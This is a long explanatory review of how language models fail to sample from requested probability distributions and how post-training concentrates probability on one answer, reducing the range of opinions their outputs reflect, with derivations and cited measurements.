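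Jang and colleagues found evidence that a requested distribution can work as an instruction about which single answer to give. When they changed a request from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, GPT-4o switched from always answering A to always answering B. When they asked for 1 and 5 equally often but never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the excluded numbers but answered 1 every time. In the 70/30 case, adding the requested percentages to the prompt widened the gap between the top two logits from 6.5 to 14.75, which made the output more concentrated.

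### Where the randomness has to come from

A predictable choice can be costly. Gu and colleagues had Google's Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, with the instruction to choose each equally often. An attacker who watches the patrol will go for the server that it inspects least, so the attack succeeds with probability

1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

where each p is the share of inspections that a server receives. Even inspection holds this to 75%, which is the best the patrol can do. Over 1,024 independent requests, Gemini 3 Flash let the attacker succeed 96.6% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash 99.9%. Each of the latter two left one server almost completely unguarded.

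Some of the bias depends on the order of the options. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose evenly among "left, right, up, down, fire", and it tended to pick "up". When they reordered the list to "up, down, left, right, fire", it tended to pick "left" and "right". A survey designer who always lists the answers in the same order could therefore mistake the model's preference for certain places in the list for an opinion.

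Gu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that post-trained models and their base models assign to the digits 0 to 9. The Think version of Olmo 3 7B put 69% on a single digit, while its base model gave every digit between 5.7% and 13.6%. The total variation distance from an even split was about 0.65 for the Think version and 0.11 for the base model. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in three other model families. The average distance from five requested distributions was about 0.20 for the base models and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained ones. The base models were still not reliable, and all of them failed on the two requests with five unequal options.

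Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they can make the choice there. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly explains that each digit should have a 1 in 10 chance, then writes that it will pick 7. Probabilities measured at the final answer may then show near-certainty about 7, even if other runs of the reasoning would have led to other digits. (The final answer can still differ from the reasoning, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro settled on 3 but answered 8.) To avoid this problem, Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off before they measured the digit probabilities. The bias remained, and when Qwen3-8B was asked for a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning, it answered 42 every time.

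The same models do much better when the prompt supplies the randomness. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked for a sample based on it. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, a model can multiply 0.639 by 7 to get about 4.47, round down to 4 and pick the colour at position 4, counting from zero. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights passed the statistical test for digits this way, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a bell curve. For the street question, a prompt could assign A to numbers below 0.5, B to numbers from 0.5 to 0.8, and C to the rest, so 0.64 would give B.

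This suggests that the models can handle the arithmetic of a distribution but lack a good source of random numbers. When Gu and colleagues had a model invent the starting number, or seed, the bias returned. *String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method from 2026, has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it. However, *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such strings contain repeated patterns, which bias the answers. Other prompting methods use outside randomness. In rejection sampling, for example, a separate program draws candidates and the model only accepts or rejects them.

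A model that can run code may still fail to produce the intended distribution over repeated requests. When Gu and colleagues had Gemini models write and run a program for each request, the results were the same every time, probably because each session started from the same random seed. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock fixed this when they followed the instruction.

Another option is to show the model its earlier answers. When the prompt included all of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's digits were close to evenly spread. But the model tended to avoid digits it had just used, and some of its batch lists repeated the same pattern every ten numbers. Such a list can have perfect proportions even though its entries depend heavily on one another. The usual standard error assumes independent draws, so it is no longer a reliable measure of the result's precision.

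### Why more samples add little variety

For N independent requests, Zhao and colleagues split the expected error into two parts:

error(N) = Δ + O(1/√N)

The error in estimating the target distribution from N samples has two parts. One is Δ, the distance between the model's distribution and the target. The other is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Drawing 100 times as many samples cuts the noise to a tenth but doesn't change Δ.

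More samples do help to find rare answers. An answer with probability ε appears at least once in M draws with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴹ. In the street example, a hundred draws are 99% likely to include C, which has a probability of 5%. But for an answer with a probability of 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. At the logit gap of 14.75 that Jang and colleagues measured, the less likely option would turn up about once in 2.5 million draws. Restoring the requested 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows no more than 2.

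High temperatures also make nonsensical text more likely. Suppose one valid token has a probability of 0.9, nine other valid tokens have 0.01 each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens split the remaining 0.01 equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The nonsensical tokens then have 84% of the total probability, while the nine rarer valid tokens fall from 9% to 8%.

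Real models can break down at much lower temperatures. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that between temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3, six of 13 models collapsed into text that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. Truncation improved the collapsed models' accuracy at 1.3 but did not improve the other models' accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0. The tests measured accuracy, so they do not show whether truncation preserves a range of opinions.

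In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and attribute the lack of variety to two faults in the models' token probabilities. One is poor *order calibration*, meaning tokens that lead to valid responses do not reliably rank above tokens that don't. To test this, they took many candidates for the next token, let the model complete the text after each one, and had a language model judge the results. In a story-writing task, valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so any cutoff either excluded valid tokens or admitted invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

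The second fault is poor *shape calibration*. Even when many tokens are valid, a few have most of the probability and the rest have very little each. This fault can occur without the first. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to name a random US state, the valid tokens ranked above the invalid ones. A cutoff based on the number of valid tokens at each step could produce all the states evenly without any invalid answers, but the ordinary truncation rules could not identify that cutoff.

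The losses multiply over a long response. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if nearly every response has to be valid, temperature sampling effectively covers at most about 2⁻ᵐ of the valid responses, where m is the number of points at which a response could continue in more than one valid way. With ten such points, that is at most about 0.1%. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including a perfect ranking and probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next.

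Their measure of diversity treats every valid response as equally desirable, which makes sense for naming a random state but not for representing the residents, because some of their views are more common than others. A model that produces few of the possible strings may also still cover many views, because thousands of the missing strings could be paraphrases of an opinion it already expresses.

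### Differences between models

In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) sort models into two types by their token probabilities. They asked eight models, most from 2023 and 2024, to write a list of several hundred numbers that followed a given distribution, and recorded the probabilities at every step. In D-models (for "deterministic"), such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the most likely number at each step usually had a probability above 90%, whatever the target distribution. In E-models (for "exploratory"), such as Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the probabilities at each step were closer to the target but still too concentrated.

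The finished lists differed much less. On a target of 10/70/10/10, the average total variation distance was about 0.23 for the D-models and 0.16 for the E-models. On a nearly even target with nine numbers, the D-models were slightly better, at 0.11 against 0.14. A D-model can give almost all the probability to one number at each step and still produce a mixed list, because that number changes from step to step. Gu, Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far a number was behind its quota and the change in its probability, so the D-models do not seem to work by keeping count and favouring whichever number is behind. They suspect that D-models plan the list as a whole, but have not tested this.

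The types are a poor guide to how a model answers independent requests. GPT-4o is an E-model in these lists, yet it nearly always gave the same answer when Jang and colleagues asked for one choice at a time. The types are more useful for predicting the effect of temperature. In Gu, Shen and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature spread out the E-models' probabilities considerably but changed the D-models' probabilities much less.

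The most common answer also differs between models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests, while five post-trained models from other families most often gave 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Pooling samples from several models would therefore add a few more peaks without producing an even spread.

Models' outputs do not always have too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent samples agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. For the residents this is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and for the 88/7/5 model it is 0.78, about twice as high. They compared four small post-trained models with respondents to three large surveys, and for three of the models the median ratio of model to human agreement was between 1.6 and 2.9. But on programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more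 varied than human programmers. A ratio of 1 would not prove that the distributions match, because a model that split 20/30/50 would have the same chance of agreement as the residents while making their least popular view the most common.

### From random numbers to opinions

When researchers test a model with random numbers, they know the target distribution exactly and don't have to choose a population or account for survey error. Failures are therefore easy to establish, but they are only limited evidence about how a model represents opinions. Hu and colleagues distinguish failing to follow a stated distribution from failing to reflect a population, and a model could have either fault without the other. A base model trained on a representative set of residents' letters might answer the street question at 50/30/20 and still be unable to produce 20/30/50 on request. A model that converted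 random seeds perfectly could produce any split it was given without necessarily having any information about what the residents want.

The biases probably have different sources too. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour 42 because it is common in their training text. That would not explain a preference for car-free streets, so the size of a model's bias on digits is a poor predictor of its bias on a political question.

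The concentration on one answer does seem to carry over. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of survey respondents and asked it to answer opinion questions as those people. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations. A real person might be just as consistent, so this is not an error in itself. But each description listed only six traits, such as age, education and party, and many people who share all six disagree. If the model always gives the same answer for such a description, its answers don't reflect that disagreement.

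The random-number tests apply most directly when a user already has the percentages and wants the model to follow them, for example by inventing 100 residents whose views split 50/30/20. In that case, an ordinary random number generator can pick each resident's view, and the model only has to write the answer. A survey designer who doesn't know the split has to rely on the model's own samples or the percentages it states, and can check either only by comparing it with real people's answers.

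## Why post-training concentrates probability on one answer

The Think version of Olmo 3 7B favours a single digit far more strongly than its base model does. Researchers call it mode collapse when one or a few responses receive most of the probability even though many would be valid. Developers rarely want this, and much of it seems to be a side effect of what they optimise. Part of it can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

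### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pre-training, but the text consists of prompts with example responses. For any one prompt, the ideal model gives each response a probability equal to its share of the examples. If the examples for the street question were the residents' own answers, the target would be 50/30/20. But a developer who wants a good answer may include only one response to such a question, or have every contested question answered in the same careful style. The ideal model then puts all its probability on that one response, or on responses in that style.

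Skobelev and colleagues prove that the method has no built-in bias towards narrow distributions. They show that the probability that two independent samples agree differs between the model and the target by at most √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the model. A model that fits its target closely therefore has nearly the same amount of variety as the target.

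A model trained on little data can be too concentrated or too spread out. Suppose a model copies the exact proportions among n randomly chosen residents. Many such models average to the correct split, but a typical one is too concentrated. The expected chance of agreement is 0.38 + 0.62/n, which is 1 for a single resident and 0.44 for ten, compared with 0.38 for the whole population. A model that starts from an even three-way split and has barely begun to learn is too spread out, with a chance of agreement of 0.33.

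### The optimum of reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with a reward R(y) for each response y. The reward might be a score from a second model that predicts which responses human raters prefer. Without a KL penalty, the model maximizes expected reward by giving only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and Perez (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

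The penalty that developers usually add depends on how far the model has moved from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. If π is the new distribution and π_ref the reference model's, training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions, and the developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

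π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum, and it gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

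Suppose the reference model matches the residents at 50/30/20, and A earns 0.1 more reward than B or C. With β = 0.05, A's probability is multiplied by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, which gives 3.7 against 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives 88/7/5. A model that represented the residents perfectly has become the skewed model of the earlier examples because of a small difference in reward. Smaller values of β make the result more extreme:

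| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.003% | 0.002% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give an example with β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of them more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

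B and C keep their ratio of 3 to 2 in every row of the table. For any two answers, GX-Chen and colleagues write

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β

When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio, whatever the value of β. If A, B and C all earned the same reward, the optimum would still be 50/30/20, but a reference model that started at 98/1/1 would also stay at 98/1/1. In mathematics, every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1. A correct solution that the reference model rarely produces can therefore become more probable as wrong answers lose probability, but its ratio to the more common correct solutions doesn't change.

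A rare answer can become more probable than a common one only if its reward is higher. At β = 0.05, C becomes as probable as A when its reward is higher by 0.05 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.046.

Researchers agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether to call this collapse. Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and credit the penalty with preventing collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that typical settings lead to collapse by design. At β = 0.01, B and C both have nonzero probability, but together they appear about once in 22,000 samples, so a survey designer would almost certainly never see them.

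### Changing the penalty

The penalty above is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the new model's responses, while the *forward* KL divergence averages over the reference model's. Many researchers expect reverse KL to settle on one peak of a distribution and forward KL to cover all of them, so switching to forward KL would seem to be an easy fix.

GX-Chen and colleagues trace this expectation to cases where the fitted distribution is too simple. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps, reverse KL picks one hump and forward KL stretches across both. A language model is flexible enough to fit both humps under either divergence. In reinforcement learning, moreover, the penalty is part of the objective, so changing it changes the optimum itself. With forward KL the optimum is

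π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the street example with β = 0.05, this gives 81/11/8. That is a little closer to the residents than 88/7/5, and B and C still have a ratio of 3 to 2.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters more when β is small. With β = 0.01, forward KL gives A, B and C about 95%, 3% and 2%, while reverse KL leaves B and C with almost nothing. As β falls, the minority answers' probabilities shrink roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially under reverse KL. Forward KL can preserve some minority answers that reverse KL would effectively remove, but it does not restore the residents' split.

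Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have focused too much on reverse KL, and that a better choice of divergence can counter the loss of diversity in training with verifiable rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that changing the divergence is not enough to match human preferences, because replacing KL with another f-divergence still leaves a bias in the optimum.

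### One reward for many raters

A reward difference of 0.1 can come from an almost even split among raters. Developers commonly show raters two responses, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If 52.5% of raters choose A over each alternative, a reward model that reflects their choices exactly will give A a reward 0.1 higher than theirs. Training with β = 0.05 then raises A's probability from 50% to 88% and lowers the two alternatives from 30% and 20% to 7% and 5%.

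Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two responses. If a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the fitted rewards differ by log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = (π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns both responses equal probability, the optimum favours the majority's response by odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. It would reproduce the 80/20 split only if β were 1. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio of majority to minority to a power between 10 and 100. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the raters' comparisons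 without a separate reward model.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse and stress that it can happen even when the reward model is accurate. In the 80/20 example, the reward model represents the size of the minority correctly, but the minority disappears during the optimisation that follows. Stopping training early can limit the damage, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the training target is still biased.

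Post-training can favor an answer that has fewer supporters than another. Skobelev and colleagues cite a proof that fitting one reward to raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others in voters' rankings. Suppose A's and C's supporters all rank B, the compromise, second, and B's supporters split evenly between A and C for second place. In head-to-head comparisons, B ties with A and beats C by 80% to 20%, while A beats C by 65% to 35%. If raters compare each pair equally often, B gets the highest reward, about 0.2 more than A, although only 30% of residents rank it first. With β = 0.05, post-training would raise B's share from 30% to about 98%.

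Raters sometimes disagree because they make mistakes, not because their values differ. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for training, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this is probably noise. When raters are merely careless, favouring the majority removes some of their mistakes. But the training objective does not distinguish a careless rater from one with a different opinion.

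The proofs also treat raters as choosing between views, but real raters judge whole responses. A resident who supports C may still prefer a clear argument for A to a muddled one for C. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly raters' opinions affect the reward for a particular view, because they cannot derive it from the formula.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Equal rewards would preserve the reference model's ratios, but raters may not give equal rewards to equally good answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found similar preferences in other settings. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure.

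Zhang and colleagues use the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is, and split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers have equal merit, post-training makes their probabilities proportional to their earlier probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so probability shifts toward the most typical answer. The effect resembles sampling whole responses at a temperature of 1/γ, but it is built into the weights.

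To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4, rather than human raters, supplied the preferences in one of these datasets.

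With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% shift to about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the total log-probability of the response. The two are the same for a one-letter answer but can differ greatly for an essay.

The evidence for a correlation is strong, but its cause is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable under a base model. Part of α could therefore reflect real differences in quality. HelpSteer also covers ordinary requests for help, so the estimates do not measure how much raters favour a familiar *opinion* when the writing is equally good.

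Typicality bias and a simple reward advantage for A affect the minority answers differently. With γ = 4.2, typicality bias turns 50/30/20 into 88/10/2, while the extra reward of 0.1 for A turns it into 88/7/5. A's share is the same in both cases, but the ratio of B to C grows only under typicality bias. Comparing that ratio before and after training could therefore help researchers tell the two causes apart, if they had a reason to think that B and C earned equal rewards for merit.

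### Collapse during training

The formulas so far describe the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to randomly output 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With ordinary KL penalties of several strengths, all runs but one converged on a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. At the optimum, equal rewards would have preserved the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process must have added to the concentration.

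Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model learns only from the responses it samples, so frequent responses get more updates. Sinha and colleagues analyse an idealised learner that has one logit per outcome and follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let aᵢ be the reward for outcome i minus the current average reward. Then logit i changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, and

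d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The push on each answer is multiplied by its current probability, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and A and B get a reward of 1 while C gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are each 0.2 above it. The push on A is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, but the push on B is only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore gains more than B even though they get the same reward, and this makes the next push more unequal. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has about 78% and B 21%. If A and B had kept their original ratio, they would have about 62% and 37%.

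Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as unavoidable even when rewards are equal, but their equation needs at least one outcome that earns less. If A, B and C all earned 1, every aᵢ would be zero and the probabilities would not move. The pull also weakens as the worse answers disappear, because A and B are then barely above the average. (Real training uses random samples, and the resulting noise could push a model off balance even with equal rewards.)

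This differs from the collapse that GX-Chen and colleagues derive. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of A and B earns the maximum reward, so the result depends on the path training takes. With a KL penalty, the only optimum keeps A and B at 5 to 3. A run could drift from that ratio early and return to it if training lasted long enough. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective remains the average reward, but adding a KL penalty changes the objective.

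They also tested the effect on a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each sample against others in its group, and added a bonus for randomness. The learner found both destinations early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. A view that can be worded in many ways might have the same advantage over an equally good view with few wordings. However, a grid is far simpler than a language model, where an update for one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

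### Randomness crystallization

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) followed two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. They gave the models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a random prime number below 50. For each task, they started the model's answer with one of 100 phrases, such as "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is" or "I'd say the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

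In the base models, the opening phrase strongly affected which numbers came up. After supervised fine-tuning it made almost no difference, and all 100 distributions were close to one that the base model had already produced for a particular phrase. Samanta and colleagues call this distribution the seed, comparing the process to a liquid freezing around a seed crystal. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the seed's most common numbers. By the final stage, the share on those numbers was about 1.4 times the base model's average in OLMo 2 and 1.3 times in Tulu 3. The share did not rise for the range from 1 to 500.

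The rare numbers did not overtake the common ones in the later stages, which is consistent with the formula for the optimum if all valid numbers earned similar rewards. A typicality bias would also explain why the common numbers gained. Samanta and colleagues did not measure the rewards, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

The evidence for the seed is weaker. It was chosen after the fact, as the closest of 100 base distributions to the fine-tuned model's, and a good match is easier to find among so many candidates. Seeds for each model family also turned up in the other family's base model, but again through a search for the closest match. Whether anyone can identify the seed before fine-tuning is still an open question.

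A model can also lose sensitivity to the prompt without giving fewer different answers. A model that split its answers to the street question 50/30/20 regardless of how each answer began would have crystallized in this sense and would still match the residents. But a base model whose answers change with the opening phrase can continue the text as many different writers might, and the fine-tuned models had lost most of that flexibility, at least for random numbers.

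## How much variety post-trained models lose

Post-training can remove a little of the variety in a model's answers or almost all of it, depending on the rewards and settings. To measure the loss, researchers sample responses to the same prompts before and after post-training and compare how varied they are. This is simple when the responses are digits, because researchers can count how often each one appears, but comparing paragraphs about car-free streets requires a rule for how different two texts are, and the choice of rule can change the conclusion.

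*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks how the variety of responses changes during the post-training of Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate versions. It covers 13 models with 7 billion weights each: the base model, three successive stages of Think, three of Instruct, and six RL-Zero models, which skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, which included summarising news, solving maths problems, writing code and stories, and responding to prompts on contested topics.

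### Four ways to measure variety

The simplest of their four measures counts the distinct words and short phrases in a set of responses, with a correction for length. It measures only wording, so paraphrases that all favour answer A can score as highly varied.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance is 1 minus this cosine, averaged over all pairs of responses (120 pairs for 16 responses).

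Suppose the embedding distance between two responses to the street question is 0.1 if they favour the same answer and 0.4 if they favour different ones. Two randomly chosen residents agree 38% of the time, so their average distance is 0.38 × 0.1 + 0.62 × 0.4, or about 0.29. For the 88/7/5 model, the average is 0.17. A model that always favours A has lost every minority view, but its average distance is still 0.1, about 35% of the residents' average, because its wording and arguments vary.

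The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of modes, or distinct kinds of response. For K responses, researchers put the cosine similarities of all pairs into a K-by-K table, divide every entry by K and calculate the table's eigenvalues λ, a set of numbers that sum to 1. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score ranges from 1 for sixteen identical responses to 16 for sixteen completely unrelated ones. If the responses fell into groups, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, the eigenvalues would equal the groups' shares. The residents' 50/30/20 split would then score 2.8, and the model's 88/7/5 split would score 1.6. Real answers to the same question always have something in common, which lowers the score. For example, three equally common views with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to each other score only 2.1.

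Contradiction scores come from a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of responses, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then average these differences and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means all the responses imply one another, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. Of the four measures, this one comes closest to measuring disagreement, but it is noisy. The classifier works on single sentences, so the method pairs sentences by position, comparing the third sentence of one response with the third of another, for example. In two long responses, those sentences may be about different things, which pushes the score towards 1 whatever views the responses express.

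### Losses at each stage

The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of modes fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8, and on school maths problems it was 1.3.

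Karouzos and colleagues link the difference in when Think and Instruct lose variety to their training examples. Two models from related families generated Think's fine-tuning examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and this raised the figure to 62%. Further training on broader examples can therefore restore some of the variety that earlier training removed. However, nobody changed the examples while holding everything else fixed, so the link between examples and variety is a correlation in one model family.

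RL-Zero kept its variety, but its six models solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems, about as many as the base model (56%), while Think solved 93%. Five of the six were rewarded for maths, code or following instructions, so the 93% figure is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would do if the rewards came from people judging opinions.

The sampling settings also affect these percentages. Karouzos and colleagues ran all the models at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95 to make the comparison equal, but the same settings can affect models differently. They remove B and C from the 88/7/5 model's answers, as Qwen3's similar settings did, while two answers from a model that started at 50/30/20 would still differ about 55% of the time. The 88/7/5 model would seem to have lost all its variety, although at a temperature of 1 without truncation it keeps 35% of the residents'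 rate of disagreement.

### Contested topics

PRISM is a collection of prompts that people from many backgrounds wrote for chatbots. Many of the prompts are about values and controversial subjects. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on 500 of them. Both finished assistants lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance, while the RL-Zero models lost between 2% and 10%.

| Measure on PRISM | Base | Think | Instruct |
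|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

The post-trained models' responses vary widely in wording but have much the same content. A researcher who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that post-training had tripled the model's variety. The same thing happened with stories, where Think's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

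Think's contradiction score barely fell and stayed above 1, so its responses still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence. Instruct's score fell below 1, which they interpreted as a loss of different positions as well as different content. The measure is noisy, so the difference between 1.04 and 0.95 is weak evidence for this interpretation.

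Think's written reasoning might narrow its answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning block, so the model went straight to its answer. They conclude that this restores no variety and that the narrowing is in the weights. The PRISM results support this conclusion well, since the embedding distance rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the base model.

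But their own figures for summaries contradict it. When Think answered without reasoning, the distance between its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and the distance between its summaries of news articles rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may consist largely of mistakes. The developers had not trained Think to answer without reasoning, and a model's output can vary more because it performs badly in an unfamiliar situation.

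### Lost views or better answers

Losing variety does no harm if the lost responses were bad. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the lost variety consists of such responses, and that post-trained models also combine several views into one longer response. They compared Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 base model, with its chat version. Their test set included 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial subjects, and they sampled five responses to each from each model.

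The chat version's responses were about 11 times as long as the base model's and more alike. The average word overlap between two responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side. The chat version gave "both" responses much more often, and it took the same position more consistently when asked again. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, it had become less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

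Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions from online forums and other sources to test whether anything useful had disappeared. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat response covered the content of each base response, and how helpful the base response was. Base responses with content missing from the chat response tended to be unhelpful. Some, such as a block of computer data, were not answers.

This is good evidence that post-training removes many low-quality responses. It is weaker evidence that post-training preserves every opinion, because an unhelpful response can still express one. If a resident writes "No, leave the streets alone", a judge of helpfulness would probably give that response a low score, so removing it would count as an improvement in quality even though a view was lost.

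Some narrowing also occurs without any post-training. When Lake and colleagues put three example questions with good answers into the base model's prompt, its helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5, and the word overlap between its responses rose from 0.17 to 0.23. Part of the lost variety may therefore come from getting a model to answer like an assistant.

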